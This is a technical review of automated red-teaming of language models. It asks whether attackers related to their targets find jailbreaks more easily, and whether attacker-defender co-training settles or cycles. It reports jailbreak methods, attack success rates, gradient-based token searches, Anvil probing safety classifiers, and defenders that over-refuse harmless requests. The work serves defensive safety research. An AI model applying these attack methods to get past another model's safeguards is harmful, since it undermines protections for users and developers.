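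The smaller GPT-6 models improved less consistently. 鲍奕龙 (Bao Yilong, 2026) reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, slightly more than its GPT-5.6 predecessor. GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80%, a failure rate of 4.20%, compared with 2.94% for the earlier Luna. OpenAI warns that its tests can change between releases, so the difference may not be a real decline.

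The GPT-6 Astra tests also include attackers that did not contribute to the model's training. In the fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from such an attacker. A harder test used attackers that could adapt over several turns, and the defender succeeded only if it resisted every attempt. OpenAI says these attackers were "quite different" from the ones used in training, and that Astra still improved on earlier models.

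## Whether a related attacker finds weaknesses more easily

GPT-Red breaks GPT models, and Self-RedTeam's attacker breaks its own defender, but neither result shows whether an equally skilled but unrelated attacker would have done as well. Being related to the target could help an attacker in several ways. If two models represent text similarly, the same prompts may fool both, so an attacker could practise on itself. A model might also predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can, and so need fewer attempts. Models that started from the same weights can also pass traits to each other through data that looks meaningless.

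A related attacker could also miss weaknesses if it shares the target's blind spots. And some attackers are better than others regardless of relatedness, so a fair test of its effect has to control for differences in skill.

### How to isolate relatedness

The simplest fair test uses two attackers and two targets, with each attacker related to one target. The success rates in this table are invented:

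| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1, related to target 1 | 60% | 50% |
| Attacker 2, related to target 2 | 40% | 34% |

Attacker 1 leads its rival by 20 points on target 1, which is related to attacker 1, and by 16 points on target 2, which is related to the rival. Suppose attacker 1's extra skill is worth S points on both targets, and being related to the target is worth R points to either attacker. Then S + R = 20 on target 1 and S − R = 16 on target 2, so S is 18 and R is 2, and almost all of attacker 1's lead on target 1 comes from skill.

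Adding the two related pairs, subtracting the two unrelated ones and halving the result gives the same answer: (60 + 34 − 50 − 40)/2 = 2. A negative R would mean that shared blind spots hurt the attacker more than its inside knowledge helped.

An effect this small is hard to detect. If each rate comes from 100 separate attempts, the standard error of R is about 5 points, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 2,400 attempts per pair. Giving every pair the same goals should help, because some goals are easy for every attacker. The calculation also works badly when rates are close to 0 or 100%, where relatedness has little room to change them. Converting the rates to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), reduces that problem.

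Most published experiments leave out at least one of the four pairs, so they give only indirect evidence about R.

### Attacks that transfer between similar models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured how well a prompt's effect on one model predicts its effect on another. They gave the same 10,329 prompts to 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt applied one of 33 jailbreak methods to one of 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request. They defined a prompt's strength on a model as its average score, and counted the prompt as successful if its best score was at least 0.5.

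To measure similarity, the researchers recorded how each model represented 10,000 harmless prompts at a layer four-fifths of the way through the network. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest representations. Two models' similarity is the number of these neighbour pairs found in both models divided by the number found in either. For example, if the models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, they have 150 distinct neighbours per prompt between them, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

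For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then calculated how often a prompt that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source model than one that failed there. The score compares prompts on the same target, so a weakly defended target doesn't raise it by itself. No pair of highly similar models had poor transfer. Prompts also transferred well between some dissimilar models, perhaps because a few jailbreak methods work on almost any model. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, transfer followed similarity more closely.

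They also tested whether making two models more similar increases transfer. They gave a "teacher" model 52,000 harmless requests and no harmful ones, then trained a "student" model from another family to imitate its answers. To preserve the student's safety training, they added 5,120 of the student's own refusals to the training data.

In the largest of three such experiments, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (the student) was trained to imitate the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 (the teacher). Their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the share of neighbours they agreed on rose from about 44% to 59%. In all three experiments, prompts that were strong on the student became more likely to work on the teacher. New attacks optimised against the student also transferred better than attacks optimised against its original version.

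This result is the best evidence that shared representations help attacks transfer. Training the student on a third model's answers would be a useful control, to check that the gain comes from becoming more like the teacher rather than from extra training. The result also suggests that shared ancestry isn't essential, since Qwen and Gemma don't share starting weights. An unrelated model can gain some of a related model's advantage by training on the target's answers to ordinary questions.

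Training one Llama model to imitate another hardly changed how similar they were. Angell and colleagues suggest that models in the same family already share much of their training, because developers often train small models on the same data as large ones or on the large ones' outputs.

Other kinds of attack transfer only between much more closely related models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images to jailbreak models that accept pictures. The images rarely worked on models they hadn't been optimised against, even when the new target used the same language model or the same image-processing component. They transferred with partial success only between checkpoints of one model, or between models with the same initial weights and slightly different training data. An image tuned to one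 network's exact weights probably exploits finer details than a role-play story does.

Both experiments transferred finished attacks from one model to another, so they don't test whether a related model is better at inventing attacks. Transfer also matters most to an attacker that, unlike GPT-Red, can't try its drafts on the target.

### Hidden signals between models with the same starting weights

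Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found an effect that does depend on whether the models are related. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a student model on the filtered lists. The student also came to prefer owls. When both models were GPT-4.1 nano, the student's rate of naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 12% to about 60%. The trait generally didn't pass between models with different starting weights.

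A simplified calculation explains why. Suppose the teacher and student both start from weights θ, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ to those weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in θ. If the student takes a training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this move with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher therefore tends to move the student in the direction of the teacher's change, even on data that has nothing to do with the trait. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument doesn't apply.

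It is less clear that this helps an attacker. The student picks up the trait because it is trained to imitate the teacher's text, while a target model only reads the attack. When Cloud and colleagues put the teacher's data in a model's prompt instead of training on it, the model didn't pick up the trait. In the training loop, the defender isn't normally trained to imitate the attacker's prompts either. The risk is greater when a developer uses a related model to write the defender's example answers, because the defender could learn unwanted traits from them along with the safe behaviour.

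### Whether models know themselves better than others do

A model with privileged self-knowledge can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same examples of that behaviour. If it is attacking a copy of itself, it might therefore recognise a promising attack before trying it.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found some self-knowledge of this kind. The researchers trained models to predict simple facts about their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the answer. They then trained other models to predict the same facts from examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3 70B was right about itself 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o is generally the more capable model, so a difference in skill probably doesn't explain Llama's advantage. But the advantage didn't extend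 to more complex tasks or to tasks unlike those in training.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage in 21 open models. They asked each model which sentences were grammatical and compared its replies with the probabilities it assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they didn't train the models to report on themselves.

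Neither experiment tested jailbreaks. Predicting whether a long, unusual prompt will get past a model's safety training seems closer to the complex tasks that Binder and colleagues' models failed at. A direct test would be to ask a model which of several hundred attacks would work on it, and compare its predictions with those of another model trained on the same results. Without evidence from such a test, self-knowledge is a weak reason to expect a copy to be a better attacker.

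### How much depends on skill

The evidence that an attacker's skill matters is much stronger. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. They first fine-tuned 22 attackers to remove their refusals, so that unwillingness to attack would not be mistaken for inability. Each attacker pursued 50 harmful goals using up to four established methods, and a goal counted as achieved if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

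Attackers with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning, succeeded more often, with a rank correlation above 0.84, while more capable targets were harder to attack successfully. Attackers' scores in subjects such as psychology predicted success better than their scores in science and mathematics, which may be because persuasion helps.

Panfilov and colleagues combined these two trends in one formula. If the attacker's MMLU-Pro score is a and the target's is t, both as fractions, the capability gap is

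δ = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t)).

Their typical fitted curve across targets is

ln(ASR/(1 − ASR)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

For an attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the best one in the study, the curve gives these predictions:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap δ | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 | 68% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.90 | 9% |

A copy of the target has a capability gap of about zero, so the curve predicts success on about 31% of goals. A more capable attacker should do better, even if it is unrelated to the target. But individual targets can differ a lot from the curve. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores suggest, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to unusually heavy safety training.

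The formula has no term for relatedness, so it can't show that relatedness has no effect. Any effect may be modest, because the curve for Qwen2.5 targets, whose attackers included other Qwen models, also predicted results on Gemini and OpenAI targets, which faced no attackers from their own developers. If Qwen attackers had a large advantage against their own family, the curve might have predicted too much success against the other targets. But those targets also had different safety training, which could have hidden the difference.

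The study contains the pairs needed to properly estimate whether a related attacker has an advantage, because models from all five attacker families were also targets. One could fit each attacker's skill and each target's weakness separately, then add a term for related pairs. The analysis would have to group models by lineage rather than by name, since Vicuna, for example, counts as its own family in the study but is a fine-tuned Llama.

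Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, showed that models can jailbreak copies of themselves. They first jailbroke a model so that it would agree to act as an attacker, then had it attack other models and its own original version. The self-attacks worked better with newer models. But attacks on unrelated models could also have a very high success rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 97.5% of goals against OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, likewise found that reasoning models could plan and carry out attacks on other developers' models with little more than an initial instruction.

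### AdvGRPO and the larger sibling

A model's skill at attacking can differ from its general capability. Panfilov and colleagues warn that their formula might fail if training turned a weak model into a much stronger attacker. AdvGRPO, which Bullwinkel and colleagues introduced in June 2026, does this.

AdvGRPO combines two rewards for each attack. For the first, GPT-4.1 scores the defender's answer from 0 to 10 on each of three qualities: how well it addresses the harmful goal (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The reward is a(c + d)/200, so an attack earns nothing if the answer ignores the goal, even if the answer is harmful. The second reward is for prompts that stay faithful to the goal, follow the assigned strategy and make sense. The algorithm normalises the two rewards separately before combining them, because otherwise the one that varies more would dominate.

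The attackers first trained against a frozen GPT-4.1. This table gives their ASR against GPT-4.1 over several turns, on two sets of harmful goals, together with results for two models whose refusals had been removed without any training in attack:

| Attacker | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 90.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before training | 59.1% | 60.0% |
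| Qwen2.5-14B, after training | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 10.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, refusals removed | 11.6% | 11.5% |

Training raised the 7B model's success rate on AdvBench by more than 60 points without making it more closely related to the target. Cloud and colleagues, citing an OpenAI developer, report that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 began from the same weights. GPT-4o was therefore the target's closest relative in the table, yet it did about as badly as Llama and worse than an untrained Qwen. GPT-4o's success rate on AdvBench rose to 45.8% when it used Crescendo, a method that starts with a harmless conversation and gradually escalates it.

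Removing GPT-4o's refusals may have damaged its ability to attack, so this result doesn't prove that relatedness was useless. The Llama and GPT-4o rows are half of the two-by-two test. On AdvBench, GPT-4o leads Llama by 0.8 points against GPT-4o's own relative, so S + R = 0.8, where S is GPT-4o's extra skill and R is the advantage an attacker gets from being related to its target. The other half would be both attackers' results against Llama 3.1 8B. If GPT-4o trailed Llama by 20 points there, S − R would be −20, and R would be about 10 points. If GPT-4o led by 0.8 points again, R would be zero.

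The trained attackers also did well against models they had not trained against. The 14B Qwen achieved 88% to 93% of AdvBench goals against models from the Phi, Llama and Gemma families. In these tests, being related to the target could have raised its success rate by only about ten points.

Bullwinkel and colleagues then co-trained two attackers, 7B and 14B, each against its own copy of a Qwen2.5-7B defender. The attacker and defender took turns every ten steps, for up to 500 steps, and half of the defender's training goals were harmless. The first four columns give the ASR on the finished defender, and the last two give the share of harmless requests it answered:

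| Attacker in co-training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

The defender became more robust when trained against the 14B attacker, a larger model from the same family, than against the 7B attacker, which started from the same weights as the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender. If sharing starting weights helped the 7B attacker, the 14B attacker's greater skill outweighed that advantage.

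The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests because each row comes from one training run. In a separate experiment with three runs of the full method, the standard deviation was 1.2 points on HarmBench, 5.4 on WildJailbreak and 5.8 on DAN. If both rows vary by that much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.7, 7.6 and 8.2 points. The gap in the table is twice that standard deviation on HarmBench and about 1.4 times on WildJailbreak, but well below it on DAN. The defender that faced the larger attacker also refused more harmless requests, so some of its extra safety may come from general caution.

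Another comparison in the same paper avoids the problem of ancestry by keeping the attacker's lineage the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated co-training with an attacker that had skipped its initial training against GPT-4.1. The average ASR on the finished defender rose from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench and from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak results varied widely between runs, but on both benchmarks, co-training with the more skilled attacker again produced a defender with a lower average ASR.

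To test whether relatedness also matters, one could add an unrelated 14B attacker whose success rate before co-training matches the Qwen attacker's. Repeating the experiment with a defender from the unrelated attacker's family would then pair each attacker with both a related and an unrelated defender.

### Attack algorithms from unrelated agents

An attacker can also write a program that searches for attacks, instead of writing the attacks itself. *Claudini* (2026) gave this task to AI agents from four developers. The agents could read more than 30 existing attack algorithms, write new ones, run them and improve them over about 100 experiments.

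The algorithms searched for a short string of tokens that would force a model to produce a chosen output. If x is the string and t₁ to t_T are the tokens of the chosen output, they tried to minimise −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), which is lowest when the model is almost certain to produce that output. The search uses the model's gradients, so it needs full access to the weights.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 produced an algorithm with an average loss of 0.24 on Qwen2.5-7B, using outputs that the agents had not seen. The best algorithm from Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26, compared with 2.10 for GPT-5.5 and 3.64 for GLM-5.1. None of these agents is a Qwen model, so being related to the target cannot explain the large differences between them.

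The best algorithms also worked on a model that was not used to develop them. Opus developed its algorithm on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, using random outputs. The researchers then tried it on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. It succeeded on all 50 test instructions, as did Kimi's best algorithm, while the best existing method succeeded on 82%. *Claudini* describes this target as unrelated to the three practice models, although it descends from Llama 3 and so comes from the same developer as one of them. The search method transferred, but the algorithm still computed new strings from the target's own gradients. With that access, a related model's intuitions about the target add little.

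Lineage was also a poor guide to which ideas an agent would find in this experiment. Kimi and Opus independently arrived at the same central idea, which suggests that unrelated agents can have similar habits. Yet two runs of Opus on another target, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, produced very different algorithms, with success rates of 75% and 80%.

The shared library of published methods may explain more of an attacker's success than its relation to the target does. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning these methods, and new ideas were rare. When Opus started with only one of the existing algorithms, its best training loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. Agents from different developers that read the same papers could miss the same attacks, so replacing a related attacker with an unrelated one may not remove every shared blind spot.

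### Anvil and the attacks that Claude missed

Anthropic's Anvil is a large test of related models in which Claude attacks other Claude models. Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system's November 2026 release. Each session sends requests to a protected model, studies the responses and revises its approach. Separate classifiers help protect the model by blocking dangerous requests and answers. Researchers can suggest opening strategies, such as splitting a request over several turns.

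Anvil did much better than human testers. In a bug-bounty programme on biological weapons safeguards, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight test questions. Anthropic ran Anvil on the same questions against three generations of classifiers. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched them in the other. In a separate test of whether models would leak their hidden reasoning, Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak, while human experts needed about 102,200.

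These comparisons don't show that being related to the target helped, because no comparable agent from another developer took part. The results suggest that skill and tools mattered instead. Anvil usually broke more targets when it ran on a stronger Claude model. It completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, compared with 75 for Anthropic's previous best system, which had no tools for probing the classifiers' scores. A stronger model and probing tools could improve an attacker from any family.

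Anvil's repeated attempts also give little sign of privileged self-knowledge. In more than 84% of sessions, it made at least five attempts in a row to find the limits of the safeguards, often by rewording or translating the same request. The hardest cybersecurity tasks took about 2,800 messages each. A model that could predict what would get through should need fewer attempts. However, many of these attempts targeted the classifiers, which Claude may know less about than its own responses.

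An unrelated agent can also find a model's weaknesses by testing it. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, drew on Anvil's example but asked the agent to repair a model instead of attacking it. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B with its refusals removed. GPT spent 12 hours testing the model, writing training examples and trying again. On questions held back until the end, the share of judgments that found harmful help fell from 71% to 0.2%, compared with 4% for Google's official release. The repaired model also refused 7% of harmless requests, up from none. GPT could measure its progress on a similar set of questions throughout, so it didn't need a related model's insight into Gemma.

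Anthropic's comparison of strategies gives the most direct evidence on blind spots. Researchers sampled attacks from Anvil and the human testers, and Claude sorted them into 54 classes. Both found 30 of the classes, the testers alone found 18, and Anvil alone found 6. Anvil therefore missed more than a third of the 48 classes that people found, despite its much better results overall.

The attacks Anvil missed were usually less effective. The median score was 0.38 for classes that only people found and 0.65 for those that only Anvil found. Anvil also scored higher than people on 21 of the 30 classes that both found. But a developer still needs to know about weaker attacks, since someone may later improve them.

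The 18 missed classes may have causes other than Claude's relationship with its targets. Anvil might have stopped exploring once it found an attack that worked, or the samples might have left out attacks that it tried. Claude also sorted the attacks, so it could have overlooked distinctions between them for the same reason that Anvil missed the classes. Testing agents built on GPT or Gemini, with the same tools and number of requests, would help separate these explanations. If they found many of the 18 classes, Claude's blind spots would be a good explanation. If they missed the same ones, the gap would be between people and language models in general.

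## Whether training attacker and defender together settles or cycles

A skilled attacker helps in training only if the defender keeps what it learns. If each new defence replaces an old one, the two models can keep adapting to each other indefinitely, and the final defender may be no safer than an earlier one. Some simple games always produce this kind of cycle, but red teaming resembles them only in part.

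### Why simple learning can go in circles

In the smallest example, one player chooses a number x to make the product xy as large as possible, while the other chooses a number y to make it as small as possible. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can change the product by moving alone.

Suppose both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so the new values are

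x′ = x + ηy and y′ = y − ηx.

Squaring and adding these gives x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1 the factor is about 1.005, so the distance grows 145-fold over 1,000 steps. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, moving further away each time.

If the players take turns, with the second responding to x′ instead of x, the drift stops, but they still circle the equilibrium on a closed loop and never get closer to it. *MAGIC* and AdvGRPO both alternate between attacker and defender, but alternation alone would not make this game settle.

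A penalty for moving away from a reference point does make it settle. Let the first player maximise xy − (λ/2)(x − a)² and the second minimise xy + (λ/2)(y − b)², where (a, b) is the reference point and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the reference point is the equilibrium itself, the steps become

x′ = (1 − ηλ)x + ηy and y′ = (1 − ηλ)y − ηx,

and the distance changes by a factor of √((1 − ηλ)² + η²). With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, that is about 0.955, so the distance halves roughly every 15 steps.

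If the reference point (a, b) is somewhere else, the players settle at the wrong place. Setting both slopes to zero gives x = λ(λa + b)/(1 + λ²) and y = λ(λb − a)/(1 + λ²). The table shows the results for a reference point of (1, 1) and a step size of 0.1.

| Penalty λ | Change in distance from the resting point, per step | Resting point | Its distance from the true equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
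| 0 | × 1.005 | None reached | – |
| 0.1 | × 0.995 | (0.11, −0.09) | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | × 0.955 | (0.60, −0.20) | 0.63 |
| 1 | × 0.906 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 |

A stronger penalty makes the players settle faster but further from the equilibrium of the original game. A penalty below about 0.05 is too weak to stop the spiral at this step size.

A KL penalty works similarly in language-model training, with the starting model as the reference point. If that model is unsafe on some kind of prompt, training may settle at the equilibrium of the penalised game while the defender is still partly unsafe on those prompts.

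### Learning rules that avoid the cycle

Regularising a learning rule doesn't guarantee that it will settle. In a widely used family of rules called "follow the regularised leader", each player adds up how well every strategy would have done so far and favours those with the highest totals. A regulariser smooths the choice so that the player doesn't switch entirely to the top strategy. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that two such players never settle in a zero-sum game whose equilibrium mixes all the strategies. If they learn in very small steps, almost every path keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started.

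The proof follows the differences between the strategies' running totals. A set of possible starting points keeps the same volume as it moves, so it can't shrink to a single point. Another quantity stays constant and keeps play within a bounded region. The players can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and each player uses just one strategy there. The earlier three-trick game fails this condition because at its equilibrium the players use each trick a third of the time.

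The player subtracts this regulariser once from a running total of payoffs that can keep growing, so it smooths the player's choices without changing the game. A KL penalty, by contrast, reduces the reward in every round and keeps pulling the player back.

Although play cycles, its average over time approaches an equilibrium. A defender that spent equal time on each of the three defences would match the equilibrium mixture on average. But developers usually release one checkpoint, and the last one might stop only one trick. To use the average strategy, they would have to keep many checkpoints and pick one at random for each conversation.

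In fictitious play, each player learns a best response to the opponent's average past behaviour, so it still accounts for tactics the opponent has recently dropped. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

Optimistic updates instead try to anticipate the opponent's next move. The player doubles the current gradient and subtracts the previous one:

x′ = x + η(2y − y_previous) and y′ = y − η(2x − x_previous).

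In the product game with a step size of 0.1, this shrinks the distance by about 0.5% per step, or roughly 160-fold over 1,000 steps. The players reach the true equilibrium because no reference point pulls them elsewhere.

AdvGame borrows this idea by judging attacks by the defender's better answers, so that the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender. It also builds on Nash-MD, a method in which the latest version of the model provably converges, without averaging over earlier versions. But that proof covers only "tabular" models, which, unlike language models, store a separate adjustable probability for every possible answer to every prompt.

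Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, keep a growing population of strategies for each side. The algorithm finds an equilibrium mixture of the current populations, trains a best response to each side's mixture, adds the new strategies and repeats. In the three-trick game, it could work as follows:

1. The populations start with the role-play attack and the role-play defence. Splitting is the best attack on that defence, so the algorithm adds it, followed by the defence against splitting.
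2. The equilibrium of this smaller game uses the role-play defence a third of the time and the splitting defence two-thirds. Encoding earns ⅔ against that mixture, so the algorithm adds encoding.
3. The attackers' new mixture uses encoding two-thirds of the time, and the best response is the defence against encoding. With that added, the equilibrium is the equal mixture, and no new strategy can improve on it.

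The algorithm moves through much the same strategies as the cycle, but it keeps each one it finds. With language models, adding a strategy requires training another model and testing it against the other side's whole population.

ARLAS keeps its population of past attackers partly "to prevent cyclic learning", according to *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025). The trained agents resisted attacks better than the original model, but ordinary training against a single attacker could also achieve that, so the comparison doesn't show that cycles would have occurred without the population.

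### Skill and cycles in the same game

Most games combine differences in skill with some tendency to cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues show how to separate the two in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. A player's skill rating is its average margin against all the players. The difference between two players' ratings is the transitive part of their result, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

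Suppose model A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 3, and A also beats C by 3. Counting each model's draw against itself, the average margins are 2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. If we use these averages to measure skill, and skill alone decided the results, A would beat B by 2, B would beat C by 2 and A would beat C by 4. The remainders are +1, +1 and −1, which form a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1. The actual results show no cycle because the skill differences are larger. Among models of nearly equal skill, the same remainders would decide who wins.

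In 2020 Czarnecki and colleagues argued that many real games are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how much strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where very weak players lose to nearly everyone, and narrow again near perfect play, where few weaknesses remain. In the wide middle, many strategies have similar skill, and the result depends mostly on the match-up. Training against a population of strategies that covers this middle can help a player improve beyond it.

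If red teaming has this shape, a defender could improve quickly at first, spend a long time replacing one weakness with another, and then improve again. A developer who stopped during the cycling could mistake it for the limit of what training can achieve. But Czarnecki and colleagues drew their conclusion from board games, video games and similar contests, so we would need separate evidence that it applies to red teaming.

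### Why red teaming might not cycle at all

Unlike a player in rock-paper-scissors, a defender sees the attacker's move, the prompt, before it responds. If it could choose its answer to each prompt independently, its best answer to a prompt would not depend on how often the attacker sent that prompt.

Paulus and colleagues use this argument to claim that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium. With a KL penalty of strength β, the defender's best reply to prompt x gives each answer y a probability proportional to

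π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model's probability for that answer and R is the reward. Suppose the starting model answers a prompt unsafely 60% of the time, an unsafe answer earns 0.5 less than a safe one, and β is 0.1. The odds of an unsafe answer fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.01, so the best reply is unsafe about 1% of the time.

The attacker's strategy doesn't appear in this formula. If the attacker sends the prompt more often, the defender could learn its best reply sooner, but the best reply would be the same. Once the defender has learned its best reply to every prompt, the attacker faces a fixed target and also has a single best strategy.

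*MAGIC* relies on the same structure for its safety theorem. Its theory has no KL penalty, so several answers could tie for best. *MAGIC* therefore assumes that the equilibrium is unique or that some rule breaks the ties.

The argument requires the reward to depend only on what the defender can see. AdvGame's judge also knows whether the original seed request was harmful, while the defender sees only the attacker's rewrite. Suppose one ambiguous question about opening a lock could be a faithful rewrite of either a burglar's request or a locked-out tenant's. The best reply then depends on how often the attacker uses the question for each purpose:

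1. If the defender answers the question, the attacker uses it to rewrite harmful seeds.
2. The defender learns to refuse it, because the question now always comes with harmful intent.
3. The attacker uses it to rewrite harmless seeds instead, and earns a reward for each refusal.
4. The defender learns to answer again.

This can produce a cycle even on a single prompt. The KL penalties might still make the players settle, but the defender's problem is no longer independent of the attacker. *MAGIC*'s training rewards have the same problem because they score refusals by the seed's label. Self-RedTeam avoids it because its judge labels the rewritten prompt, so the defender's reward depends only on that prompt and the defender's response.

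### How prompts become coupled

Training a language model on one prompt changes its answers to many others, because it can't learn a separate answer for every possible prompt. This lets a defender resist attacks it has never seen, but it also means that training against one attack can weaken the defence against another.

Suppose an attacker can send either disguised harmful requests or harmless requests that look suspicious. The defender earns +1 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and −1 for the opposite. Let q be the share of requests that are harmful. If the defender can't tell the two kinds apart, it refuses both at the same rate, p. Its average reward is

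q(2p − 1) + (1 − q)(1 − 2p) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, the reward is xy, which is the same game that spiralled outwards at the start of this section. The defender refuses more when most requests are harmful, so the attacker switches to harmless ones. The defender then refuses less, and the attacker switches back to harmful requests.

Now suppose the defender can partly tell the requests apart. It refuses harmful ones at rate p_H and harmless ones at rate p_B. Let x = p_H + p_B − 1 measure its overall tendency to refuse, and let d = p_H − p_B measure how well it discriminates. The average reward becomes

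xy + d.

Better discrimination raises the reward whatever the attacker does, so d can improve steadily. The overall tendency to refuse can still swing back and forth with the attacker's choice of requests, so a single red-teaming run could show both steady progress and cycling. If the defender discriminates perfectly, it refuses every harmful request and no benign ones (p_H = 1 and p_B = 0), so x = 0 and the cyclic part disappears.

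Self-RedTeam and MAGIC both draw equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds, which keeps y near zero as long as the attacker's rewrites are faithful. This suppresses cycles between refusing too much and refusing too little, but it doesn't prevent cycles between different methods of attack.

Limited capacity could cause such cycles. The three-trick game cycles because the developer can train a defender thoroughly against only one trick. A model with billions of parameters can probably learn to stop more than three tricks, though a small adapter may have less capacity.

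Forgetting seems a more likely cause, because a model can lose a skill it no longer practises even if it has the capacity to keep it. The swinging rewards in Safety Self-Play fit this explanation, but replay changed the attack success rate only slightly, which suggests that most of the defences survived without it.

### What happened in language-model training

In OpenAI's controlled runs with GPT-Red, the attack success rate repeatedly fell and recovered, but Wallace and colleagues showed through cross-play that the attacker was still making lasting progress. A success rate that rises and falls is therefore not enough to show that training is cycling.

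Training can also get stuck as the attacker's prompts become less varied. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* measures this variety as the average distance between attacks on the same goal. After 12 attacker updates, the distance had fallen 50% from its value before training when the defender was frozen, and 11% when the two were trained together. Updating the defender delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it.

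In the experiment, attacks that most resembled a previous success on the same goal succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled a failure. This advantage persisted after defender updates, so the attacker still benefited from repeating similar attacks. If the defender had been forcing the attacker to move from one trick to the next, its updates should have made recent successes a poor guide to what would work next.

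The defender's updates may have been too small to change this. Each used at most 64 pairs of responses to attacks and took about 12 optimisation steps. The experiment also ran each training method only once. A different random seed or a faster-learning defender might produce a different result.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say they trained AdvGRPO until its rewards converged, but they found that the variety of attacks collapsed. Two recent techniques for preventing this didn't help. The rewards could have levelled off because the attacker had stopped trying new kinds of attack. GRPO can also stall when all of an attacker's attempts fail, even if a successful attack exists.

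AdvGame's training curves were smooth when the models learned from comparisons, but erratic when they learned from numerical scores through GRPO. The paper doesn't test whether the erratic runs were cycling. AdvGRPO used GRPO successfully with alternating updates, a pre-trained attacker and several separate rewards, so AdvGame's instability probably came from the training set-up rather than the game itself.

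In Self-RedTeam, the defender started badly and then improved as the attacker's success declined. Liu and colleagues plot the average of three runs, which helps show a common trend but can hide cycles. If the runs swung up and down at different times, their average could look almost flat.

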